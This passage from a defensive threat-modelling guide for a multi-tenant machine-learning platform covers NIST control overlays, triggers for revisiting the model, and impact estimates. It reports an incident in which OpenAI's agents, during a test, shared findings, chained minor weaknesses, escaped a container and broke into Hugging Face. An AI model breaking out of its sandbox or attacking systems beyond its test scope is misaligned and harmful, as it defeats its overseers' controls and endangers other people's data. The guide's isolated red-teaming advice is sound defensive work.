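The overlays should help an operator show customers and auditors that it has chosen its controls systematically. But none of the planned use cases covers a company that runs programs for untrusted users, so the operator will have to combine the overlay for developers with general controls on access and separation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025) lists NIST's finished taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as a related publication, but the taxonomy is more useful for protecting a tenant's model than for protecting the platform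 from the tenant.

### When to reopen the threat model

A threat model goes out of date when the platform or its attackers change. The team should review it after any of four kinds of change.

**A new file format** brings a new parser, and possibly features that read other files or run code. The team should add rows to its inventory and upload test files before tenants can use the format. It should do the same for a major update to an existing parser.

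**A new background worker** is a new execution point, and its developer will be tempted to reuse an account that already works. If a new thumbnail worker ran under the old worker account, an attacker could again use a malformed image to reach the job image and 2,000 tenants. The control plane can prevent this by starting only workers that have their own accounts.

**A new shared credential** can undo the most valuable repair even if nobody changes the repair itself. Suppose a team speeds up training with a cache of tenants' datasets and gives every job the same key to it. An attacker can then affect 2,000 tenants again, rather than 1, without an escape, and the small virtual machines no longer affect the result. The operator can search regularly for credentials shared by different tenants' jobs.

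**More capable AI attackers** change the estimates even when the platform stays the same. OpenAI concludes from its own incident that organisations should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. In that incident, its agents shared what they learned and combined weaknesses that might have looked minor separately. The team should therefore reassess any weakness it accepted because it seemed minor.

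The 10% chance of escape is also too low for a node without the latest kernel patches, given the container escape at OpenAI. If escape is certain, the expected number rises from 5.9 to 50 with a limited node credential, and from 200.9 to 2,000 with a powerful one.

The most direct way to keep up is to repeat the inside tests with a newly released model as the tester. The operator has to treat that model as a hostile tenant from the start, because OpenAI's agents were also taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The model should work on a copy of the platform that has no real tenants' data, no working production credentials and no route to the internet, including through a package mirror.
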